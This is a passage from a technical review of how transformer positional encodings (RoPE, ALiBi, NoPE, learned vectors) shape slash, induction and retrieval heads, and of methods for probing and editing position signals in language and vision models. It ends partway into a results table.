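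When the rotation speed was wrong for the task, accuracy varied with the answer's position in the list. Accuracy was lowest in the middle when rotation was too slow for the index task, and highest in the middle when it was too fast for retrieval. A third task, finding the pair with the most recent occurrence of a symbol, depends on both content and position. A model with one rotation speed could not solve it, but a model with two planes could, using an unrotated plane to match the symbol and a slowly rotating plane to choose the latest match.

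### Slash patterns: one curve for every token

A head that always looks back by the same number of tokens produces a diagonal line in an attention plot with a row for each attending token. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how RoPE models produce these lines, using Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 500 real texts, each cut to 6,000 tokens. A head counted as a slash head if it gave an average of at least 10 per cent of its attention to one offset. All three models had such heads at offsets below five.

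Cheng and colleagues then replaced the texts with 500 sequences of random tokens. The slash heads generally gave their preferred offsets at least as much attention as before, and most kept half or more of the original amount. Their patterns therefore do not depend on meaningful text, as expected of positional heads.

The explanation lies in the queries and keys before rotation. If the keys for all tokens point in nearly the same direction, a table of those keys is close to rank one, meaning that a single direction accounts for almost all of it. In the slash heads of each model, either the queries or the keys had more than 90 per cent of their squared size in one direction, on average. Their lengths also varied little. If both vectors are nearly constant, the score becomes a function of distance alone:

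$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_r A_r \cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_r + \varphi_r\big).$$

Here $A_r$ is the strength of plane $r$ and $\varphi_r$ sets the distance at which it peaks. These two numbers, for each of a head's planes, are enough to calculate the head's positional kernel without specifying which token is repeated. In general a RoPE head has a different kernel for each key, but for each of these heads one curve is a good approximation. The approximation is less reliable when only the keys are nearly constant, because the curve can still change with the query.

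The constant direction plays the same role as the constant component in Wendler's construction. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all share a component along its axis, and the query and key weights of the slash heads emphasise that component. Qwen's queries and keys include learned bias vectors large enough to outweigh the differences between tokens. Wendler suggested finding positional heads by looking for query and key weight matrices of rank one. That search would probably miss these heads, because Cheng and colleagues found that the heads' weight matrices have much higher rank. The low rank appears only in the queries and keys computed from real token vectors.

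To see which planes matter, Cheng and colleagues left six planes at a time unrotated and recalculated the attention. Stopping the fast planes weakened the slash patterns most, followed by the medium and then the slow planes. This fits the worked example, in which the fast planes supply most of the difference between neighbouring tokens. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training a simplified two-layer model by gradient descent produces a slash head in the first layer. The proof assumes embeddings on a cone and a suitable set of frequencies, so it shows that these conditions are sufficient but not that real models need them.

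Llama and Qwen also showed fainter lines at large offsets, including one at 937 tokens in the first layer of Qwen. Cheng and colleagues detected them by lowering the threshold from 10 per cent of attention to 0.1 per cent. In a 6,000-token text, a head that spread its attention evenly would give an offset of 937 about 0.04 per cent on average, so the lower threshold is less than three times that baseline. The lines persisted on random tokens, which suggests they are real, but it is unclear whether so little attention affects what the model does.

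### Finding induction heads from the weights

Both of the previous methods require running the model on text. The measure $\rho$, which Bento calculates from a head's query and key weights, does not. It compares the part of the QK matrix that changes with distance to the part that remains when rotation is removed. Its behaviour is easy to calculate for a head that uses only one plane and treats all directions within it alike. In that case,

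$$\rho = \text{average of } 2 - 2\cos(\Delta\,\theta) \text{ over } \Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

For a head with 64 dimensions, the original base and a context of 4,096 tokens, the value is about 1.9 for the fastest plane and about 0.03 for the slowest, so a low value indicates a head whose weights favour slow planes.

Bento calculated $\rho$ for every head in four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and also scored each head for induction on repeated random sequences. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74 across the four models. The ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7 per cent of heads with the lowest $\rho$ in TinyLlama, and among the lowest 30 per cent in Mistral 7B.

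An induction head must match a token to its earlier copy at any distance, so it makes sense that it avoids fast planes. The previous-token information it needs comes from another head, which does need fast planes. A low $\rho$ is not enough to identify an induction head, because any head that matches content over long distances may have a low $\rho$ too. In Mistral 7B, which has 1,024 heads, an analyst would have to test about 300 candidates to be sure of including the top ten induction heads. The measure can narrow a search, but the analyst still has to run the model to confirm each head's function.

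Bento also tried using $\rho$ to decide which heads to edit. The edit was YaRN, which rescales the rotations so that a model can handle longer texts. Bento applied it to Mistral 7B with a factor of four, first in all heads and then only in the half with the highest $\rho$.

| Version | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| YaRN in all heads | 19.4 | 163.0 |
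| YaRN in the half with the highest $\rho$ | 12.9 | 130.3 |

The targeted version did less damage, but both edits made the model much worse. The targeted version may have done less damage only because it changed half as many heads. Comparing it with edits to a random half, or to the half with the lowest $\rho$, would show whether the measure had picked the right heads. Both tests also used lengths that Mistral can already handle, so they could not show whether targeting helps with longer texts.

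### Retrieval heads and the slow planes

Retrieval heads copy needed information from far back in the text. At such distances, the angle between query and key in the fast planes could be almost anything, so those planes cannot consistently support a match. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) argued that models therefore learn to leave these dimensions largely unused. In a toy retrieval task, a head trained with RoPE gave the fast dimensions little weight, unlike a head trained without it.

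They then tested Llama 3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that each came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Masking the 32 fastest of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads changed average accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. Masking the 32 slowest lowered it from 54 to 15 per cent in Llama, from 57 to 37 in OLMo and from 59 to under 1 in Qwen. With only the 16 slowest masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60 to 14 per cent when the answer was in the first document, but did not fall when the answer was in the last, next to the question.

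Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated this kind of test with more controls. The model had to recall a random five-character passphrase from a sentence hidden in long passages from old books. In OLMo-2, disabling the 87 heads that attended to the passphrase reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while disabling 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. Then, on texts of 4,096 tokens, Bayram set a chosen number of dimensions to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads.

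| Dimensions removed, out of 128 | Accuracy without the slowest | Accuracy without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, nor did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. Removing the slow dimensions from retrieval heads raised perplexity on general text by only 0.9 per cent in OLMo-2 but by 10 per cent in Qwen2.5, so in Qwen these dimensions evidently have other functions as well. Removing slow dimensions from half of the detected retrieval heads also reduced recall in all five models that Bayram tested, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

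The choice of heads was less reliable than the effect. Bayram identified retrieval heads in two ways, and the lists overlapped by only 14 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 36 per cent in Mistral. Removing the slow dimensions from Mistral's supposedly unrelated heads also damaged recall under the first list, but not under the stricter second list. An analyst using the first method to edit retrieval in Mistral could therefore have chosen many of the wrong heads despite its significant result.

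Bayram interprets the slow planes as carrying long-range position information, while Barbero and colleagues prefer the explanation that these planes match content. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two because setting a plane to zero removes both the rotation and the content match. Leaving the plane unrotated, as Cheng and colleagues did for slash heads, removes only the position signal. If retrieval survived that change, the slow planes would be carrying content. This outcome is likely because p-RoPE models, which are trained with unrotated slow planes, predict text well, but a model trained with the rotations might depend on them.

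Bayram found no sign that a larger RoPE base reduces the number of retrieval heads. Llama 2 had 42 with a base of 10,000, and Llama 3.1 had 47 with a base of 500,000. OLMo-2 had 87 with the same base as Llama 3.1, and Qwen2.5 had 59 with a base of 1,000,000. These models also differ in training data and architecture, and all of them use RoPE, so the comparison can't show whether another encoding would produce more or better retrieval heads.

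### Entangled scores and fixed axes

The case against RoPE as an interpretable encoding is that position and content multiply each other inside every rotating plane, so neither has a score of its own. The case for it starts from the fact that those planes are the same from one head to the next. In a head without rotation, the individual dimensions of queries and keys have no fixed meaning. An analyst could multiply all the keys by any invertible matrix $M$ and all the queries by the transpose of its inverse, and every score would stay the same:

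$$\left(M^{-\top} q_i\right)\cdot\left(M k_j\right) = q_i \cdot k_j.$$

For a head with 64 dimensions, $M$ has 4,096 free parameters. Bento shows that RoPE reduces these to 64, two per plane, because the only changes that preserve the whole family of position-dependent QK matrices are a rotation and a rescaling within each plane. *GaugeRoPE* (2026), which develops a way to run attention on compressed keys, also shows that no fixed linear map that carries the original rotations exactly can mix planes of different frequencies.

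Analysts don't have to search for the axes along which a rotary head encodes distance. They can measure a plane of rotation, stop its rotation, or compare it with the plane of the same frequency in another head. With learned absolute vectors, they have to find each model's position directions from its weights. But the rotary axes organise only position. Training determines what content a head places in a given plane, and a single plane may contribute to matches between many kinds of token.

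The remaining freedom also limits which measurements make sense. Chiang and Yogatama used the size of the query weights as a quick guide to how much a dimension matters, but doubling the query weights and halving the key weights within one plane changes no attention score. This may be one reason the guide works poorly. Bayram found that retrieval heads had smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5 but larger ones in OLMo-2, and that removing the 16 dimensions with the largest weights did not affect OLMo-2's recall. This rescaling does not change the product of a plane's query and key lengths, or $\rho$.

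The effect of the entanglement depends on the head. It nearly disappears in a slash head, because the content hardly varies between tokens. It is small over ordinary distances in a head that relies on slow planes, because the rotation hardly varies. Heads that combine varied content with faster rotation, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, are more difficult, and the analyst still needs a separate curve for each key. A head of the kind Gibson described, whose function changes with the position of the key, would belong to this group, and a summary score for the whole head could easily miss it.

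## Position that models work out without being given it

BLOOM and GPT-2 small both compute position signals beyond those their positional encodings supply. This computation is easiest to follow in models with no positional encoding (NoPE), which have no other source of position information.

### Counting with an even head

Suppose a head gives the same score to every token it can attend to. Counting positions from 1, the causal mask lets the token at position $n$ attend to $n$ tokens, so the softmax gives each of them a weight of $1/n$. Now suppose the first token has a marker, a component equal to 1 that is 0 in every other token, and the head's values read only this component. The head's output at position $n$ is then

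$$o_n = \frac{1}{n}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a single layer of a model with no positional encoding (NoPE) can recover absolute position. In their construction, an attention head averages over the current token and all earlier ones, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. Its output at position $n$ is therefore $1/n$, which is 1 at the first token, 1/2 at the second and 1/100 at the hundredth. A wide enough MLP in the same layer can then turn $1/n$ into $n$ or another function of position. The construction's use of a start token is realistic, since many models put one before every text.

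Later layers can then compute distances. If a head's query at position $n$ contains the pair $(1, -n)$ and its key at position $j$ contains $(j, 1)$, their product is

$$(1,-n)\cdot(j,1) = j - n = -(n-j).$$

This is the same penalty that ALiBi applies, and multiplying the query by a constant changes the slope. A NoPE model could therefore contain a head that behaves like an ALiBi head, but an analyst would have to find its slope in the weights.

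The signal weakens later in the text because the difference between neighbouring positions shrinks. This difference is $1/n - 1/(n+1) = 1/(n(n+1))$, which is 0.5 for the first two tokens, 0.009 around the tenth and one millionth around the thousandth.

Without a marker, the mechanism needs some other difference between tokens. If a NoPE model reads one word repeated many times, with no start token, every head averages identical vectors, so every token has the same vector in every layer. In ordinary text the tokens differ enough to produce a signal. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that in an untrained model, whose attention is nearly even, the variance of the attention output at position $n$ is proportional to $1/n$, as it is for any average of $n$ independent random values. They froze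 such a model, fed it random vectors and trained a probe to read position from the result. The probe worked, and did better with more layers. In a trained NoPE model, the lowest layer still followed the $1/n$ pattern closely, but higher layers did not.

### What trained models do without an encoding

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained otherwise identical models with and without positional encodings. The table gives their perplexities. The first two columns are for text-generating models with 247 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The third is for a model like BERT, which fills in hidden words and has no causal mask.

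| Encoding | WikiText-103 | The Pile | The Pile, no causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

With the causal mask, the NoPE model trained on the Pile came within 0.05 perplexity of the model with learned position vectors. Without the mask, training failed, as expected from the symmetry argument. NoPE was still the worst of the four methods in every comparison, and its gap to ALiBi was wider in smaller models, at 2.2 points with 125 million parameters.

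Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe on each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models to predict a token's position among 1,024. At the input, the NoPE model's vectors contained no position information that the probe could use. Within four layers, they contained more information about absolute position than the ALiBi model's vectors, and by the middle of the network, about as much as those of the model with learned position vectors. The predictions were accurate near the start of a text and less precise further on, as would be expected from a signal that flattens like $1/n$.

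To check that the model uses token order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly uses order, but it could do so without using the absolute position that the probe recovers, for example by using only the distances between tokens.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found some evidence that models without positional encodings (NoPE models) work out the distances between tokens. They trained small models with and without encodings on a set of reasoning tasks and compared their attention patterns. The NoPE patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's learned biases, which depend on distance, and least similar to those of models with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE. However, the measure compares only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so two layers that share one pattern could look alike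 even if their other heads are quite different.

In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda trained a small NoPE model to output the previous token, which it could do only by working out the order of the tokens. A two-layer model learned the task. One layer would not be enough, as in the "dog bites man" example, but a second layer can use whatever the first has computed about position. The experiment shows that suitable weights exist and that ordinary training can find them.

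### Neighbours that resemble each other

A model could also recover order from the similarity between tokens' vectors. Two neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their attention outputs are similar. If attention is even and the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $n$ and $m$, with $n$ the earlier, is

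$$\cos(o_n, o_m) = \sqrt{n/m}.$$

The output at position 10 has a similarity of 0.95 with the output at position 11 and 0.5 with the output at position 40. Since vectors have similar lengths after LayerNorm, a head could give nearby tokens higher scores with a QK matrix that simply compares two vectors.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, looked for this pattern in six-layer NoPE models trained on four tasks: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding a digit's place in a string, and describing how a string had been reordered. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was the more similar one, so chance would give about 0.5. In untrained models, the score rose from 0.48 at the embeddings to 0.98 after one layer. In trained models, it reached 0.98 in the third layer and fell to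 0.82 by the last.

Zuo and colleagues also compared similarity with Chi's variance signal by training probes on each. In the trained models' second to sixth layers, positions predicted from a vector's similarity to the last token's vector correlated with the true positions at about 0.9, compared with 0.35 to 0.55 for positions predicted from variance. Similarity is the more reliable cue after training, at least in these small models with inputs of 32 tokens. But they did not test whether the models use it, and they point out that neither cue is precise enough to explain how the models solve tasks that require exact positions.

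### Positions counted in words and names

All the signals described so far measure position in tokens, but language often requires other units. A word may be one token or three, so "the previous word" has no fixed offset. Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* uses the term "emergent positional embeddings" for signals that give a token's place in units such as words, names or sentences. Some researchers describe a related idea in list retrieval, where ordering IDs number the items of a list. None of the encodings supplies such a signal, so a model has to compute it from the text.

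Nanda tested whether GPT-2 small represents the positions of words. Each input had the same opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe took the residual stream at the last token of each word, a third of the way through the model, and predicted which of the seven words it was. The probe could usually distinguish second words from third words even when their last tokens were at the same absolute position, so its predictions did not depend only on the position table. It was much less accurate on later words.

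Nanda suggests a mechanism that is a variation on the even head. A head attends to the last full stop or line break with a score of 3, to each token that begins a word with a score of 1, and to nothing else. After $w$ words, the share of attention on word beginnings is

$$\frac{w\,e^{1}}{e^{3} + w\,e^{1}} \approx \frac{w}{w + 7.4}.$$

This value rises from 0.12 to 0.21 between the first word and the second, but only from 0.45 to 0.49 between the sixth and the seventh, and by less than 0.001 between the 97th and the 98th. A model that counts this way would therefore do better to restart at each sentence, and Nanda expects signals like "third word in the fifth sentence" rather than "word 98".

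The experiment took an afternoon, and Nanda lists its weaknesses. Later words tend to have later absolute positions, so the probe could partly rely on absolute position. It could also detect whether a token begins with a space, which marks a one-token word and so suggests a higher word count at a given position. Nanda also did not test whether the model uses the directions that the probe found.

The evidence is stronger for names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This circuit may use pointer arithmetic. Some late heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and another group makes them less likely to copy John, the repeated name. The second group does this by sending a token signal, which identifies the name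 John, and a position signal, which indicates where John first appeared, regardless of the name.

Wang and colleagues separated the token signal from the position signal by patching in the steering heads' outputs from altered sentences. Averaged over many sentences of this type, the model normally scored "Mary" 3.55 higher than "John". Reversing the token signal reduced this lead to 1.77, while reversing the position signal put "John" ahead by 0.99. Across all combinations of the two signals, the position signal had more than twice the effect of the token signal.

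This position signal is not an absolute token position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings, which move both names further along, the lead barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. But they kept the distance between the two Johns constant, so the signal could still be that distance, the relative pointer they suspected, or it could be the order of the names, first or second. Nanda favours order, citing Variengien's point that the information transfers between templates that put the names at different absolute positions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also describes the signal as "first or second".

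An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by patching between sentences in which the mentions of John are different distances apart. For example, replacing "went to the store" with "were thinking about going to the store" puts them three words further apart without changing which name comes first. If the patched signal still worked, it could not depend on the exact distance.

A clean encoding makes only the position signal it supplies easy to read. ALiBi's slopes and RoPE's frequencies describe distance in tokens, so an analyst couldn't use them to identify which head distinguishes the first name from the second. Under any encoding, the analyst would have to find that head with probes and patching. Both examples of position that a model works out come from GPT-2 small, which has learned position vectors, so it is unknown whether another encoding would make such signals easier or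 harder to find.

### How much the derived signals matter

These signals may be too weak or too local to matter much, in which case an analyst who understood the explicit encoding would understand nearly everything about position in the model. Several of the results above fit this view, since the $1/n$ signal fades and probes lose accuracy further into a text. Measurements on RoPE models also support it. Ruscio and colleagues calculated how much absolute position adds to a prediction of attention from distance alone. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, it explained another 25 to 31 per cent of the variance for the first five positions, averaged over heads, but less than 2 per cent beyond the first 25 tokens.

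Some heads are exceptions to that average, including a Mistral head for which absolute position explained another 24 per cent across whole texts of 256 tokens. The measure also detects only a steady effect of token position, so it would miss a head that responds to the second name in a sentence.

A small signal may also be hard to remove. In a Llama model, deleting the single direction that best predicted position reduced the effect by only 3 per cent, while disabling 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17 per cent. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many directions and partly produced by the softmax, whose denominator has more terms for later tokens. Such a signal is harder to inspect than a table of position vectors.

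In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether models depend on the position signals they derive themselves. They continued training several versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, including one with RoPE and one with NoPE, and isolated a position part by averaging over 32,000 texts, much as Song and Zhong did. Only about the first four tokens had distinctive position parts after one layer, but every position had one by the seventh. Removing the position part of the first four tokens in the attention layers raised the NoPE model's perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000, while removing their remaining, text-dependent part raised it only to 8.20.

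The ablation probably removed more than position, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that later tokens get their position from the first few. Ruscio and colleagues found that when every text begins with the same start token, that token's vector is identical in every text, and in Llama and Mistral it is about 14 times as long as a typical mid-text vector. Averaging over texts would then count the whole vector as position. Removing it would also remove the attention sink, which could damage the model for reasons other than the loss of position information.

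The ablation method affects whether an explicit encoding appears to make a model less dependent on signals it derives. The same ablation, which removes each position part, raised the RoPE model's perplexity only from 6.06 to 12.28. But when Dong and colleagues instead replaced each position part with the average over all positions, perplexity rose above 1,000 in both models.

The name experiment is better evidence that a derived signal can matter, because it reversed the signal without removing anything else the heads do. The signal is local, since it concerns two names in a short passage, but reversing it was enough to change the model's answer. The equivalent test for word positions would be to ablate the probe's directions and see whether any head stops attending to the previous word.

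## Editing position in trained models

The positional encoding affects how easily an analyst can make a previous-token head attend two tokens back without changing anything else in the model.

RoPE allows the most direct edit, which changes the position index that this one head uses for its queries. If the query at position $i$ rotates as though it stood at $i-1$, the score for an earlier token $j$ becomes

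$$\frac{q_i^\top R_{j-(i-1)}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The edit gives each earlier token the attention score it would have had one position closer, so the peak moves from the previous token to the one before it. The edit works in any layer and doesn't change the values or any other head in that layer.

In a model with learned position vectors, an analyst could replace $p_i$ with $p_{i-1}$ when computing a first-layer head's query. This would probably not work in GPT-2 small, because the main previous-token heads are in later layers and use the position signal that the model computes from the causal mask. The analyst would have to edit that signal instead.

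With ALiBi, moving the query's index has no effect at all:

$$-m_h\big((i-1)-j\big) = -m_h(i-j) + m_h.$$

In ALiBi, reducing every distance by one raises every score by the same $m_h$, which the softmax cancels. Changing the slope only widens or narrows the head's kernel, which always peaks at the current token. T5's biases are more flexible, because swapping the biases for distances 1 and 2 would move a peak from one distance to the other.

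| Encoding | Natural edit | What it leaves intact | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned or sinusoidal vectors | Swap, replace or delete a position vector | The token embeddings | The vector reaches every head, the values and later layers |
| ALiBi | Change one head's slope | Queries, keys, values and the layer's other heads | It cannot move the kernel's peak |
| RoPE | Stop one plane's rotation, or change one head's position index | Values, the layer's other heads and the unrotated query-key match | The effect on the score depends on both tokens |
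| NoPE | Crop the causal mask, or edit position in the residual stream | The weights | There is no separate position setting to change |

The effect of adding the same number to every token's position index depends on the encoding. With RoPE or ALiBi, the output should not change, because the offsets between tokens stay the same. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that shifting the positions of the prompt "The capital of France is" did not affect Llama 3's output. Rounding can make this invariance inexact, and Schröder and colleagues cite evidence that 16-bit arithmetic distorts the offsets in RoPE.

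Models with learned position vectors are not guaranteed to treat a sentence the same way when it starts at a different position. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) shifted whole sentences and tested whether models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Performance dropped sharply in GPT-2, OPT and BART, but much less in RoBERTa. GPT-2 predicted more than 70 per cent of the sentences best when they started at the usual position. On other language tasks, larger OPT models were if anything more sensitive to the shift than smaller ones. An analyst who swaps position vectors in such a model therefore needs a control, because moving a sentence can reduce performance even when the order and spacing of its words stay the same.

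Tests of ALiBi edits are harder to find. *Position Interpolation Improves ALiBi Extrapolation* (2023) takes a model trained on texts of length $L$ and, without further training, multiplies every slope by $L/L'$ when the model reads a longer text of length $L'$, so doubling the length halves the slopes. This method shows that slopes can be changed after training, but it changes every head at once. Schröder and colleagues trained a new model for each set of slopes, so their results do not show how a trained model responds to a change in one slope.

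### The old position in a saved key

RoPE creates a trap in activation patching. Suppose an analyst saves a key $k$ from position $a$ in one prompt and inserts it at position $b$ in another. For a query at position $i$, the new score depends on when the analyst saved the key:

$$\text{before rotation: } \frac{q_i^\top R_{b-i}\,k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{after rotation: } \frac{q_i^\top R_{a-i}\,k}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

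If a key is saved before rotation and then moved, the model rotates it by the angle for its new position. A key saved after rotation already includes the rotation for its original position $a$, so the head computes its attention score as if it were still at $a$.

For example, an analyst might move a key from position 12 to position 9, with the query at position 15. The key is now six tokens before the query, but if the analyst saved it after rotation, the head still scores it as though it were three tokens before. In the fastest plane, the cosine is 0.96 at six tokens and −0.99 at three, so the head scores what should be a strong match in that plane as a strong mismatch. The analyst could wrongly conclude that the key's content does not matter.

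Patching in a key saved before rotation gives the same result as patching in one saved after rotation when the source and target positions are the same ($a = b$). This is the case for prompts such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" if the analyst patches each position into the same position. The results differ when one prompt has a longer opening or a name that takes an extra token, because matching words then sit at different positions. Neither method is always right, since saving before rotation tests what the key's content does in a new place, while saving after rotation transfers the content together with its old position. The same choice applies to queries.

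Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, save queries and keys before rotation and then recalculate the scores, so they can change one plane's rotation at a time. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) instead patches a head's output. The stated reason is that several query heads share one key head in many current models. Patching the output also avoids the problem with rotated keys, but it tests something different because the output already reflects where the head attended in the first prompt.

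ALiBi itself adds no position information to the keys, because the model applies the distance penalty after multiplying queries and keys. With learned position vectors, every first-layer key contains the position term $W_K\,p_a$, so the analyst has to subtract it or patch only the token embedding. Under any encoding, keys from deeper layers may also contain position information that the model computed itself, so even a RoPE key saved before rotation may still contain information about its old position.

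### Stored and recomputed position in vision transformers

The most detailed comparison of position edits under two encodings comes from image models. In October 2026, Mannes and colleagues compared four vision transformers that use learned absolute vectors with four that use RoPE. These models split an image into a 14-by-14 grid and treat each of the 196 patches as a token. The researchers trained probes to identify a patch's exact position (chance is 0.5 per cent) or its row or column (chance is 7.1 per cent). They also measured spatial structure, meaning how closely the similarity between two patches' vectors follows their distance on the grid. Because neighbouring patches often look alike, they shuffled the image content among the positions for both measures.

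An SAE with 3,840 features was trained on the residual stream entering the third of twelve layers in each model with learned vectors. In the main model, ten features responded to particular rows and ten to particular columns. Nine in each group covered one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and together they covered the grid in order. The other three models had between 18 and 24 row and column features.

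Setting the 20 features to zero reduced the accuracy of the exact-position probe from 99.7 to 22.9 per cent, while setting 20 random features to zero left it at 99.1 per cent. The features for rows and columns were also separate. Removing the row features reduced a probe's $R^2$ for the row coordinate from 0.99 to 0.51 but hardly changed its score for columns.

But the SAE does not reconstruct all of the residual stream. When Mannes and colleagues added back the remainder, with the positional features still at zero, the exact-position probe recovered to between 57 and 93 per cent across the four models. The 20 features therefore hold most of the grid-like structure, but removing them does not erase position from the model.

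The researchers also tested whether image classification depends on the positional features. They moved each patch's positional features to the same patch of another image, which keeps the position correct, or to a different patch of the same image, which makes it wrong. The table gives the results for the main model. For every edit to the SAE's features, the researchers added back the SAE's reconstruction error.

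| Edit | Exact-position probe | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.2% |
| Features moved to the same patch of another image | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Features moved to another patch of the same image | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Features set to zero | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| Similarly active random features set to zero | not reported | 76.6% |
| Original position vectors shuffled among patches | 100% | 28.5% |

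The two moves are a good comparison because both replace real feature values with other real values, but only one gives the wrong position. Across the three models with a classifier, performance fell 24 to 31 percentage points more with the wrong position than with the right one. The last row shows the limits of a probe. Shuffling the original vectors still gives each position a distinctive vector, so a probe can learn the new assignment perfectly, but the model's weights were trained with the old one.

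The SAE method failed on the RoPE models. In the main RoPE model, reconstructing the residual stream with an SAE changed the measure of spatial structure by up to 0.21 even with no features edited, compared with about 0.06 in two models with learned vectors. The features were also much less specific to particular rows or columns.

Editing the rotations was cleaner. Each head in the larger models has 32 rotation planes, 16 for rows and 16 for columns. A plane's rotation can be stopped exactly and reversibly by replacing it with the identity matrix. In the main RoPE model, stopping the row planes in every layer reduced the row probe's accuracy from 65.5 to 7.8 per cent, close to chance, while the column probe's accuracy stayed at about 63 per cent. Stopping the column planes had the opposite effect. Stopping 16 random planes reduced both probes' accuracy to about 41 per cent. The separation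 was less clean in DINOv3, where stopping the row planes also lowered the column probe's accuracy by 7 points.

Positional information also returned when the edit covered only some layers. Mannes and colleagues stopped all rotations in the first six layers and restored them in the last six. By the last layer, the four models had recovered 50 to 71 per cent of their usual spatial structure. When they stopped only one axis's rotations, the probe for that axis recovered to only 21 to 47 per cent of its normal level. The models with learned vectors did not recover in this way. In one of them, the exact-position probe was still 91 per cent accurate at the last layer of the intact model, but when the researchers removed the positional features at the third layer, its accuracy stayed near 12 per cent throughout.

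This contrast comes partly from the design of the edits. Restoring the rotations gives a RoPE model its source of position again, whereas a model with learned position vectors adds them only once. The contrast doesn't mean that RoPE models can recover position information without rotations. In a model with learned vectors, one early edit to the position signal in the residual stream can have a lasting effect, but an edit to a RoPE model usually has to cover every layer that could recompute the signal.

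Particular heads did much of the rebuilding, usually for one axis. Keeping rotations off in head 6 in the last six layers of the main RoPE model lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 points and the column probe's by 0.1. In each of the three RoPE models with a classifier, the head most important for rebuilding spatial structure was also the one whose loss reduced accuracy the most, by 4.3 to 7.6 points. The researchers chose this head before measuring accuracy, so the test is fair. With the early rotations intact, however, removing the same head's rotations reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. "Head 6" here means six separate heads, one in each layer, which have the same number but share no weights.

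Another model used both learned position vectors and rotations. Turning off the rotations slightly raised a probe's accuracy at reading exact position, from 85.1 to 88.6 per cent, but reduced classification accuracy from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. The probe could still read position from the learned vectors, but they did not replace the rotations' role in classification.

### What does not carry over to text

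Ordinary text has no equivalent of separate rows and columns. All the planes in a language model encode the same coordinate at different speeds, so stopping some of them removes sensitivity to a range of distances rather than to a whole axis. The control that stopped 16 random planes, which weakened both probes without eliminating either, may be a better guide to what would happen in a language model.

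These image models also have no causal mask, and the rotations are their only source of position. Both probes therefore fell to about chance when Mannes and colleagues stopped all the rotations. A language model would still have its causal mask as a source of order after the same edit.

The image and language models also derive absolute position differently. RoPE supplies only offsets, and the image models use the edges of the image as anchors. At the input to the fifth layer, row and column probes were 95 to 100 per cent accurate for patches at the edge but 14 to 56 per cent accurate in the middle. The beginning of a text can also serve as an anchor, and Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position matters most in the first few tokens of RoPE language models. But tokens in a causal model cannot attend to later tokens, so the end of the text cannot serve as an anchor for them. Texts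 also vary in length, while these images always had 196 positions.

Even for image models, the comparison has limits. Only one pair of models, one with each encoding, had the same training recipe. The main edits, removing features and stopping rotations, can show where each model stores position information, but they are different kinds of edits, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

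### Stopping rotations in a language model

Shi and colleagues made the closest edit in a language model. In a finished RoPE model with 380 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, they stopped the rotation in two neighbouring planes at a time, in all heads. They then tested the model on six tasks that require finding information in a text and on short common-sense questions. The table shows some of their results, with the planes numbered from 0 (fastest) to 31 (slowest).

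| Planes stopped | Tokens per full turn | Retrieval accuracy | Common-sense accuracy |
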